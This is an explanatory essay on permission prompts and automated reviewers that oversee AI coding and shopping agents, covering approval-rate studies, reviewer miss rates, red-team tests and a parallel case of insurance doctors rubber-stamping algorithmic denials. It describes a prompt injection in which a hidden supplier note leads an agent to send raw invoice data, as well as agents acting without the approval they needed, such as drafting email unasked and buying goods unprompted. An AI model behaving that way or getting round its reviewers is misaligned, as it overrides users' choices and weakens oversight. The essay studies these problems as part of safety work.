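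A person can read every word of a permission prompt and still wrongly approve it, because the danger sometimes lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

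Some actions that seem to need approval don't produce a prompt at all. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and afterwards said it had inferred permission from the user's request.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August and announced that an automated reviewer would take over most approvals by default. Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests many users approve by reflex, though it also says most of the requests are probably safe.

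As with doctors who override drug warnings, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention. Suppose 1 request in 100 is dangerous. A careful developer refuses it and, to be cautious, two harmless ones. A careless developer refuses 3 in 100 at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful developer stops every dangerous one, while the careless developer stops 3% of them.

The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous too. Users may have become less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

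Anthropic contrasts the 3% of commands that users refuse with the 39% of Claude's proposed plans that they reject. So users do read some requests and are willing to say no. But people have more reasons to reject a plan, which covers a whole task, is written in ordinary language, and comes when changing course is still easy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent works. Of these, 65% said they did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command, so even a developer who read every request would probably reject more plans than commands.

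### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by planting dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The automated reviewer judged the same 1,053 commands.

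The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the automated reviewer allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
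| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated reviewer stopped alone, and about one in ten would still have gotten through. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the ones it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

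Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Alert fatigue within a session explains only a small part of this result. If the testers had kept up their early rate of 17% throughout, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved more than 870. Most testers were missing dangerous commands before they had much time to tire. Some may have brought the habit of clicking yes from earlier work.

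### Would developers do better on their own code?

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own files were at risk. A tester could have read a command that deletes everything and approved it because nothing of value would be lost. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of developers by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Developers working on their own projects may therefore catch more than the testers' 13.6%. But even at three times that rate, they would catch about 41%, less than half the automated reviewer's rate.

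The study setting explains the decline over a session less well, since the testers had as little at stake at the start as after 50 prompts. But they may have grown bored faster than people who cared about the code.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it was about to replace the prompts. This is unlikely to have affected the count, which the vendor recorded, but it could have affected the choice of commands, which Anthropic's article does not list. A company knows which commands its own reviewer is good at blocking, and might favour them without meaning to. That could inflate the 89%, but it would not explain why people missed clearly dangerous commands.

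An earlier test suggests how much the 89% might be inflated. In March, Anthropic ran the automated reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and the reviewer missed 17% of them, compared with 11% of the planted commands. The planted commands may have been somewhat easier to catch, or the reviewer may have improved between the tests. The August experiment also reports no false-alarm rate, and a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. The March test largely rules out such blanket refusal, since the reviewer blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

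The drop from 17% to 5% is the least certain finding. Anthropic does not say that it randomised when the dangerous command appeared. People who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so they may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts before the command appeared. The late group would then have included a larger share of careless testers from the start, which could explain much or even all of the drop, but not the overall rate of 13.6%.

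An approval also doesn't prove that the tester didn't read the command, since some may have read it and missed the danger. Decision times would help separate these cases, because nobody can weigh a long command in one second, but Anthropic did not publish any.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These users had their own projects at stake, but they had also chosen their settings, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also excludes sessions that the system did not flag.

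The experiment is good evidence that people who approve commands while busy with other work miss most of the dangerous ones. It is much weaker evidence about people who review carefully. In March, Anthropic itself wrote that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks each action.

### What independent studies found

In two experiments by other researchers, people caught far more bad requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions.

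| Experiment | Requests that people should have refused | Share they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The set-up probably explains much of the difference. In the two independent experiments, participants had no task other than judging requests, and bad requests were so common that anyone paying attention would soon expect more. With the conventional prompt, participants in the study by Hossain and colleagues also refused 8% of the harmless requests, whereas Claude Code's users refuse only 3% of all requests. Developers at work are evidently less suspicious than volunteers in an experiment, so they probably catch a smaller share of bad requests.

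Some of the approvals that Yan counted as failures may have been deliberate, because participants distinguished between actions. When they were asked to approve each action individually, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. In another of Yan's groups, an automated reviewer handled eight of the 18 actions, and participants judged the other ten. They blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, a slightly smaller share than the group that judged all 18 did. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, and neither experiment could check whether performance collapses after 50 prompts.

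Many developers say they don't read permission requests closely. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners about permissions and let them choose more than one answer. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt that constant approvals defeated the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". People may overstate how careful they are, so the true share who read carefully could be lower.

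In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did so. The share was lower for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%) than for requests to access the internet or connected tools (36%).

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The two groups probably differ in some way the survey did not measure, since learning about incidents is unlikely to make anyone careless.

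Experiments on other kinds of oversight suggest why people miss problems. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks to do with agents that an attacker had secretly turned against them. Only 8.6% noticed anything odd when the only warning was a notice at the start. The share rose to 20% with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. Technical experts did no better than others. One participant explained, "I was more focused on solving problems."

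In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Participants were often confident while missing faults that caused no visible error, but they readily spotted faulty code when a check failed. A dangerous command waiting for approval has not run yet, so the reviewer has no failure to notice.

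Oversight can still do some good. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* compared how people coped with manipulative websites alone and while supervising an agent. According to Hossain and colleagues, supervising helped people avoid the manipulation, but it also narrowed their attention and added to their mental load.

### Lessons from browser warnings

Browser makers faced a similar problem more than a decade ago. *Alice in Warningland*, by Akhawe and Felt, recorded how Firefox and Chrome users responded to more than 25 million security warnings. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm that a connection is secure.

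Users continued past Chrome's SSL warning much more often, 70.2% of the time. WeLiveSecurity's *warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70 of security alerts* (2013) quotes the researchers' two possible explanations, that users were ignoring valid warnings or that the browser was "annoying users with invalid warnings". Claude Code's 97% approval rate could have the same two explanations. But users continued past warnings at rates ranging from 10% to 70%, which shows that people don't dismiss every warning they see.

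The difference between the two browsers also suggested that design mattered. *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (Almuhimedi, 2014) tested whether pictures, extra steps or visual style might explain the difference, using six versions of Chrome's warning that users saw 130,754 times. Google later redesigned the warning. Help Net Security's *Browser security warning redesigned with partial success* reports that 58.3% of users heeded the new version in a test, compared with 30.9% for the old one. After the release, the share of users who stayed away from suspect sites rose from 37% to 62%.

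*Improving SSL Warnings* says the project failed to produce a warning that users understood well. It credits the redesign's success in changing users' behaviour to visual cues that steered them towards the safe choice.

A coding agent can't use that approach for every prompt. People usually lose little by leaving a suspect website, but a prompt that steered developers towards "no" would mostly block useful work. Strong visual cues make more sense for the few commands that software already classifies as dangerous. Prompts for those commands should at least look different from a request to run the tests.

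### Giving reviewers the missing context

Better information can also help. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different amount of context.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
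| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the reviewer learns from the combined statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The reviewer still has to compare this with the instruction to send totals only.

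Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The further gain from combining them in one statement could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The statement also did not help with violations that depended on several steps. The last two groups each approved 7 of 30 such requests.

Prompts with more context take longer to review. At the median speeds, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the combined statement. Reviewers in the last group also refused 14% of the harmless requests. If only 1 request in 100 were unsafe, a developer who behaved the same way would refuse about 18 harmless requests for each unsafe one. Few developers would continue reviewing this way for long, so detailed prompts are best reserved for a few consequential actions.

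The statement also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues tested the software behind it separately, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the reviewer sees a reassuring summary of a harmful action. Even an accurate display can make people too sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new way of showing the steps taken by a computer-using agent. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

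Giving reviewers something concrete to check may help. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, though those developers may simply be more careful. Still, a prompt to delete files could similarly list the files and show whether a backup exists.

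## Why users switch approvals off, and what replaces them

Even a well-designed approval prompt stops the agent until someone answers it, and the waiting can take longer than the work. Suppose a job takes an agent four hours and needs 20 approvals, one after another. A developer who answers each within a minute adds at most 20 minutes. If she checks the screen only every half hour, each request waits 15 minutes on average, and the job takes nine hours. If she goes home after starting it, the agent stops at the first request and waits until morning.

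OpenAI has published a snapshot of how often its own staff would face such stops. Codex does most of its work in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit one project and run local commands, but can't reach the internet or change the rest of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) counts 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, about one in 14, had to cross its boundary, and each would have interrupted the user under manual approval. Many requests of this kind are mundane, such as fetching a web page or running a short script. The snapshot is illustrative, and the proportions vary with the task and how strictly the user has configured the sandbox.

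### Bypass mode and standing permissions

Many users respond by turning the prompts off. In June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, according to Anthropic. Users can also write a rule that approves a whole class of commands in advance. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. About 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

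Some of these rules amount to bypass mode. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the AI run Python programs that delete files, send data or start any other program. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, though it is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a dangerously broad one. Otherwise, about half did. OpenAI also found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff had the Python rule, and that one person's settings always let Codex start a second copy of itself with the checks off.

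Anthropic's *Permission modes* recommends bypass mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't damage the user's computer. Some of the sessions in the 25% figure probably ran in one, where skipping approvals is a sensible choice. But Claude Code warns users and asks them to accept responsibility only the first time they use the mode. Even in bypass mode, it asks before a few drastic deletions, such as erasing the user's home folder. A recent version has a setting, whose name includes "EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS", that turns off this prompt too.

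Neither company has measured how much of this avoidance comes from delay and how much from tedium. Trębacz and colleagues mention both, and Anthropic says that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards bypass mode. The remedy depends on the cause, because clearer prompts might help a bored reviewer but won't help someone who wants the agent to work overnight.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

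An Anthropic study published in February 2026 suggests that people change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Blockchain News reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of the agent's work), up from about 5%.

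Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that experienced users step in when something looks unusual. That would be a reasonable way to supervise, since it would focus their attention where it is needed. But interruptions may also increase partly because users who approve everything in advance can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step. Anthropic's own text, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that manual approval was the default, so some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their preferences as they learned how. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

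Interrupting works only if someone is watching and the mistake, unlike the one at PocketOS, is slow enough to stop.

### How the automated reviewers work

Anthropic and OpenAI now let users have a second AI model approve or refuse actions, as an alternative to constant prompts and bypass mode. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and OpenAI calls it Auto-review.

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without review. Edits inside the project usually skip review too, and programmers can check and undo them with version control. The automated reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that Claude hands to another agent. Claude Code also suspends broad standing permissions, such as the Python rule, while auto mode is on, because they would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip review.

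As Anthropic described it in March, the reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter allows or flags each action, erring towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower stage reasons through it and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's tests, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the second stage cut that to 0.4%. However, the second stage let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which raised the share missed in real cases from 6.6% to 17%, a trade-off Anthropic accepted.

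Codex depends more on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the reviewer judges only requests that would otherwise have needed a person's approval, such as a command that needs the internet or an edit outside the permitted folders. Routine actions inside the sandbox run without its review.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web requests and uses of connected services | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, visit a new website or use certain connected services |
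| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages, the project's instructions and the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's visible comments, and its relevant actions and their results |
| After a refusal | The agent gets a reason and looks for a safer way | The agent gets a reason and must find a safer way or ask the user |
| When it stops relying on the reviewer | After 3 refusals in a row or 20 in total, it shows prompts again | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, it ends the turn |

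The two reviewers receive different information, and each design has a drawback. Anthropic hides the agent's comments and the results of its actions from its reviewer, partly to keep out hostile text in files. It also found that including the comments and results made the reviewer worse at spotting actions that went too far. But without them, the reviewer may be unable to trace where a detail came from. If Claude tries to cancel a job the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether Claude looked up the name or invented it. OpenAI's reviewer can see the lookup and can occasionally run its own read-only checks.

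Users keep some control in both systems. A Claude Code user can write a rule that always forces a prompt, and Codex still asks the user directly before it controls an app on their computer. A Codex user can also override a refusal for one retry, though the reviewer may refuse again. Claude Code's reviewer never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

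### From 720 requests to three

Of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven and stopped to ask the user in the other three. A developer who would have faced 720 interruptions therefore faced three, and had time to spend several minutes on each.

Those three were the requests that the reviewer refused and Codex could not replace with something safer, so they were not necessarily the most dangerous of the 720. Any request the reviewer wrongly approved was among the 713 that no person saw. OpenAI's tests give a rough estimate of how many there were. If all seven refusals were right and the reviewer catches about 90% of dangerous requests, then the 720 included about 7.8 dangerous ones, and the reviewer approved a little under one of them. The estimate is lower if some of the refusals were mistakes.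 But the 90% comes from invented cases, and the reviewer may do worse on real ones.

### When nobody is there

Even three requests are too many for a job that runs with no one present. Programmers can start Claude Code from a script, where it has no way to show a prompt. In March, Anthropic's design ended such a run after repeated refusals. By late November, Claude Code instead refused each blocked action and let the agent carry on. This keeps one blocked step from ruining an overnight job, but it weakens the limit on refusals, which Anthropic had introduced to stop an agent that kept pushing for something the user would not want. An unattended agent can now keep trying until the job ends.

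When a drastic deletion still produces a prompt in auto mode or bypass mode, Claude Code shows a two-minute countdown in the terminal and refuses the deletion if nobody answers. Pressing any key stops the countdown. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code refuses further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message. This is much safer than the 60-second timer Anthropic added to questions in July, after which the model was told to proceed.

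The automated reviewer can also fail to answer, for instance when a server times out. Claude Code then refuses the action. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal, and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action is unsafe. Cursor's software made no such distinction when it reported unanswered questions as skipped.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification, unless the user's instructions call for it. This saves time, but the user loses some chances to correct a misunderstanding. An agent could work all night on the wrong thing, because a reviewer that looks for dangerous actions won't stop safe ones.

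### How often the reviewers are wrong

Both companies have tested their reviewers, and Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack its reviewer for two weeks.

| Test (all 2026) | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: real actions that overstepped instructions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Anthropic, March: invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
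| Anthropic, March: ordinary actions by its staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Anthropic, August: dangerous commands planted in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research, for Anthropic: invented attacks | Not published | 12% missed, then 7% after changes |
| OpenAI, April: invented cases of overstepping | Not published | 9.7% missed |
| OpenAI, April: invented attacks through hidden instructions | Not published | 0.7% missed |

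The 17% is the most realistic of these figures because it comes from actions Claude actually tried to take, but it is also the least precise. It amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic had tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

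Later results are better but not directly comparable. After Apollo's first attacks, Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On a second set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. So the improvement extended beyond the examples Apollo had shared. Nobody has published a new result for the 52 real cases.

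OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers only three kinds of attack. When Trębacz and colleagues include destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate rises to 9.8%, although they say most of the extra misses weren't serious. They also report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks what users would allow, but it doesn't measure false alarms exactly, because some of those users had probably approved requests they should have refused.

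Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, all with hostile instructions hidden in material the agent would read. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how good Anthropic's reviewer is. It provides more evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, which reduced successful attacks from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published these results.

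### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's most direct evidence that auto mode prevents harm comes from comparing flagged work sessions. Serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

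The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode causes more harm overall. Suppose users run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged automated ones would be harmful, making auto mode slightly worse. The ranking reverses whenever the system flags automated sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That could happen, since auto mode allows longer sessions with more actions that might trigger a flag. The system could also flag automated sessions less often than manual ones, which would make auto mode look even better. Anthropic has not published either flagging rate.

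It has not published the number of sessions either. Chance could hardly explain the gap if there were 1,000 sessions of each kind, but with 100 of each, the gap would be about six sessions to two, which could easily be luck.

The grading may also favour auto mode because the automated reviewer and the grader apply nearly the same test. The reviewer blocks harmful actions that the user didn't authorise, and the grader counts harmful actions that the user didn't explicitly request. If a developer in manual mode approves a risky command that she wants but never typed a request for, the grader may still count it against manual mode. If the reviewer and the grader are similar models, they may also miss the same kinds of harm.

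The users had also chosen their own modes, and all the sessions came from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Some people using manual approval may have had standing permissions as broad as the Python rule, so they would never have seen a prompt for many commands. Auto mode suspends such rules, so part of its advantage may come from that and not from the reviewer's judgement, though users would still benefit.

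The finding fits the tester experiment, in which people approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. It is reasonable to think that auto mode is safer than approving by reflex, but how much safer is uncertain, and the comparison can't show that auto mode is safer than careful review. Anthropic could get a much better answer by randomly assigning new accounts to the two modes and grading a random sample of all their sessions, with human graders checking some of the results.

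### The case for keeping people involved

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) argues that models can't yet verify what users want without asking them. Users write vague instructions such as "fix this bug", so a reviewer that compares actions with the instructions has little to judge them by. Even a perfect model could not infer some of the missing information, because two people can type the same request and want different things. The paper cites an experiment in which letting coding agents ask questions about vague tasks raised their success by up to 74%.

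They add that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate the reviewer too, since both are language models. A rule the user writes directly is more dependable. Software can check with certainty whether a file is inside a permitted folder, but a model has to guess whether reading another file is "relevant" to the task.

Their remaining argument is that the industry agrees with them. In a survey of 21 agent products as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a task, and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. The second finding was already doubtful when the paper appeared in May, because the survey included Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic had described its reviewer in March, and OpenAI had released Auto-review in April. Both reviewers consider whether the user authorised the action.

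The argument about missing information is stronger. It explains why Anthropic's reviewer most often fails over consent, which a more capable model would not necessarily fix. But a person's knowledge only helps if they read the request. Wang and colleagues accept this, and describe users of today's prompts as "OK-button machines". They want software to handle clearly safe actions and ask people about risky ones. As many of these questions as possible would come before work starts, while the user is still thinking about the task.

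The companies partly agree with Wang and colleagues. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security or protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. They disagree with Wang and colleagues mainly about who should decide in doubtful cases. For users who know in advance what they want to forbid, the best available option is a written rule in the settings file, which stays in force. Auto mode also respects an instruction such as "don't push" (don't upload code to the shared copy), but it can lose track of the instruction when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

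### Defaults in December 2026

Automated review went from an experiment to the default in Claude Code within a year. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview that users had to turn on. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and by late November it was the default on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Anthropic said on 22 October that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on individual and team plans. People who had already chosen another mode keep it, and organisations set up to handle US medical records still start with manual approval. Everyone else now has to choose manual approval if they want to check each action.

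OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In May, Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*). A version released in August lets users hand approvals to the automated reviewer by adding "--approve-for-me" when they start the program (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). Employers can restrict the choice. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox, so they can't switch off all the limits (OpenAI, 2026). When the company's security software reports unusual behaviour, an AI agent examines the logs and passes its analysis to the security team.

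Consumer agents that spend money still ask more often. An early example was Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on the customer's behalf. The *Operator System Card* lists financial transactions, sending emails and deleting calendar events among the actions that need explicit confirmation. This rule depended on the agent following it. In February 2025 Operator bought a journalist some eggs without asking, according to the NZ Herald, and the tip, delivery and other fees came to more than $18.

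OpenAI introduced its newer personal agents, called dots, in September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and budgeting among their tasks. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported, and they can send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. The service began on 13 November for US subscribers to the more expensive Pro plan. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. A fingerprint is harder to give by accident than a click, and it proves that the right person was there, but that person may still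 have approved without reading the total.

OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. In June it agreed with Visa to build a system that could eventually let agents buy things without a manual checkout each time. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set spending caps, limits on which shops an agent can use, and rules for when it must ask. These are also standing permissions, but better ones than the Python rule. With a cap of $50 a week, a user can lose at most $50 in a week, however poor the agent's judgement. Email is harder to limit, because a single message can accept a contract or reveal a secret, and the user can't take it back. A sensible rule would let the agent write freely to a short list of people and save all other messages as drafts.

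## Human sign-off required by rule in insurance claims and the EU AI Act

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurer's decision to refuse a claim on medical grounds, so insurers cannot switch off this check as developers can switch off approval prompts. The European Union has adopted a broader rule for AI systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. It is much harder for a regulator to check that someone thought about a decision than to check that they signed it.

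### How Cigna's doctors signed denials

In autumn 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with bone pain, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The insurer Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill. A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors who review claims, had signed the letter saying the test was not "medically necessary". ProPublica traced the refusal to a system called PxDx in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation with The Capitol Forum based on internal records and interviews with former staff.

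Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system used a list of certain tests and treatments, with the diagnoses that Cigna thought justified each one. Software compared each claim's procedure code with its diagnosis code. If the two matched, Cigna could pay automatically. If they didn't, the software marked the claim for denial and sent it to a medical director. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and a doctor who used to work there put the time for a batch of 50 at ten seconds.

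Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the company's records. That is about 100 hours of work. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors and was "not efficient".

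Before PxDx, processing a denial could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests, so the company often paid the claim. PxDx made small claims worth denying. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. A denial stood if the patient did nothing, so inaction favoured the insurer. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although documenting one would normally have required a test. An independent reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the blood test.

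### Cigna's defence

Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine claims and that, because the review happens after treatment, nobody loses care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, it said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another. It also said its directors would reverse a denial if an appeal supplied evidence that the treatment was necessary.

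The two accounts are partly compatible, since a doctor can look at codes and a policy without opening a patient's file. Suppose a batch contains 50 claims with the same mismatch. A doctor who thinks about it for a minute has spent 1.2 seconds per claim and may have made a sensible decision about the rule. But the doctor has not considered any of the 50 patients, some of whom may have had the test for a good reason that the codes don't show.

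### The lawsuit over the button

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' sign-off met that promise. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this argument, holding that such a plan can't be read to let an algorithm make the decision while a doctor merely "pushes the button". The judge also wrote that doctors who allegedly spend 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm.

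At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish how long the doctors took. The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. Three of the six patients lost their remaining claims because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx had not handled their bills.

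Two claims survived, one alleging that Cigna breached its duty to plan members and the other that it broke California's unfair competition law. Both concern how Cigna made its decisions, so the patients could win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

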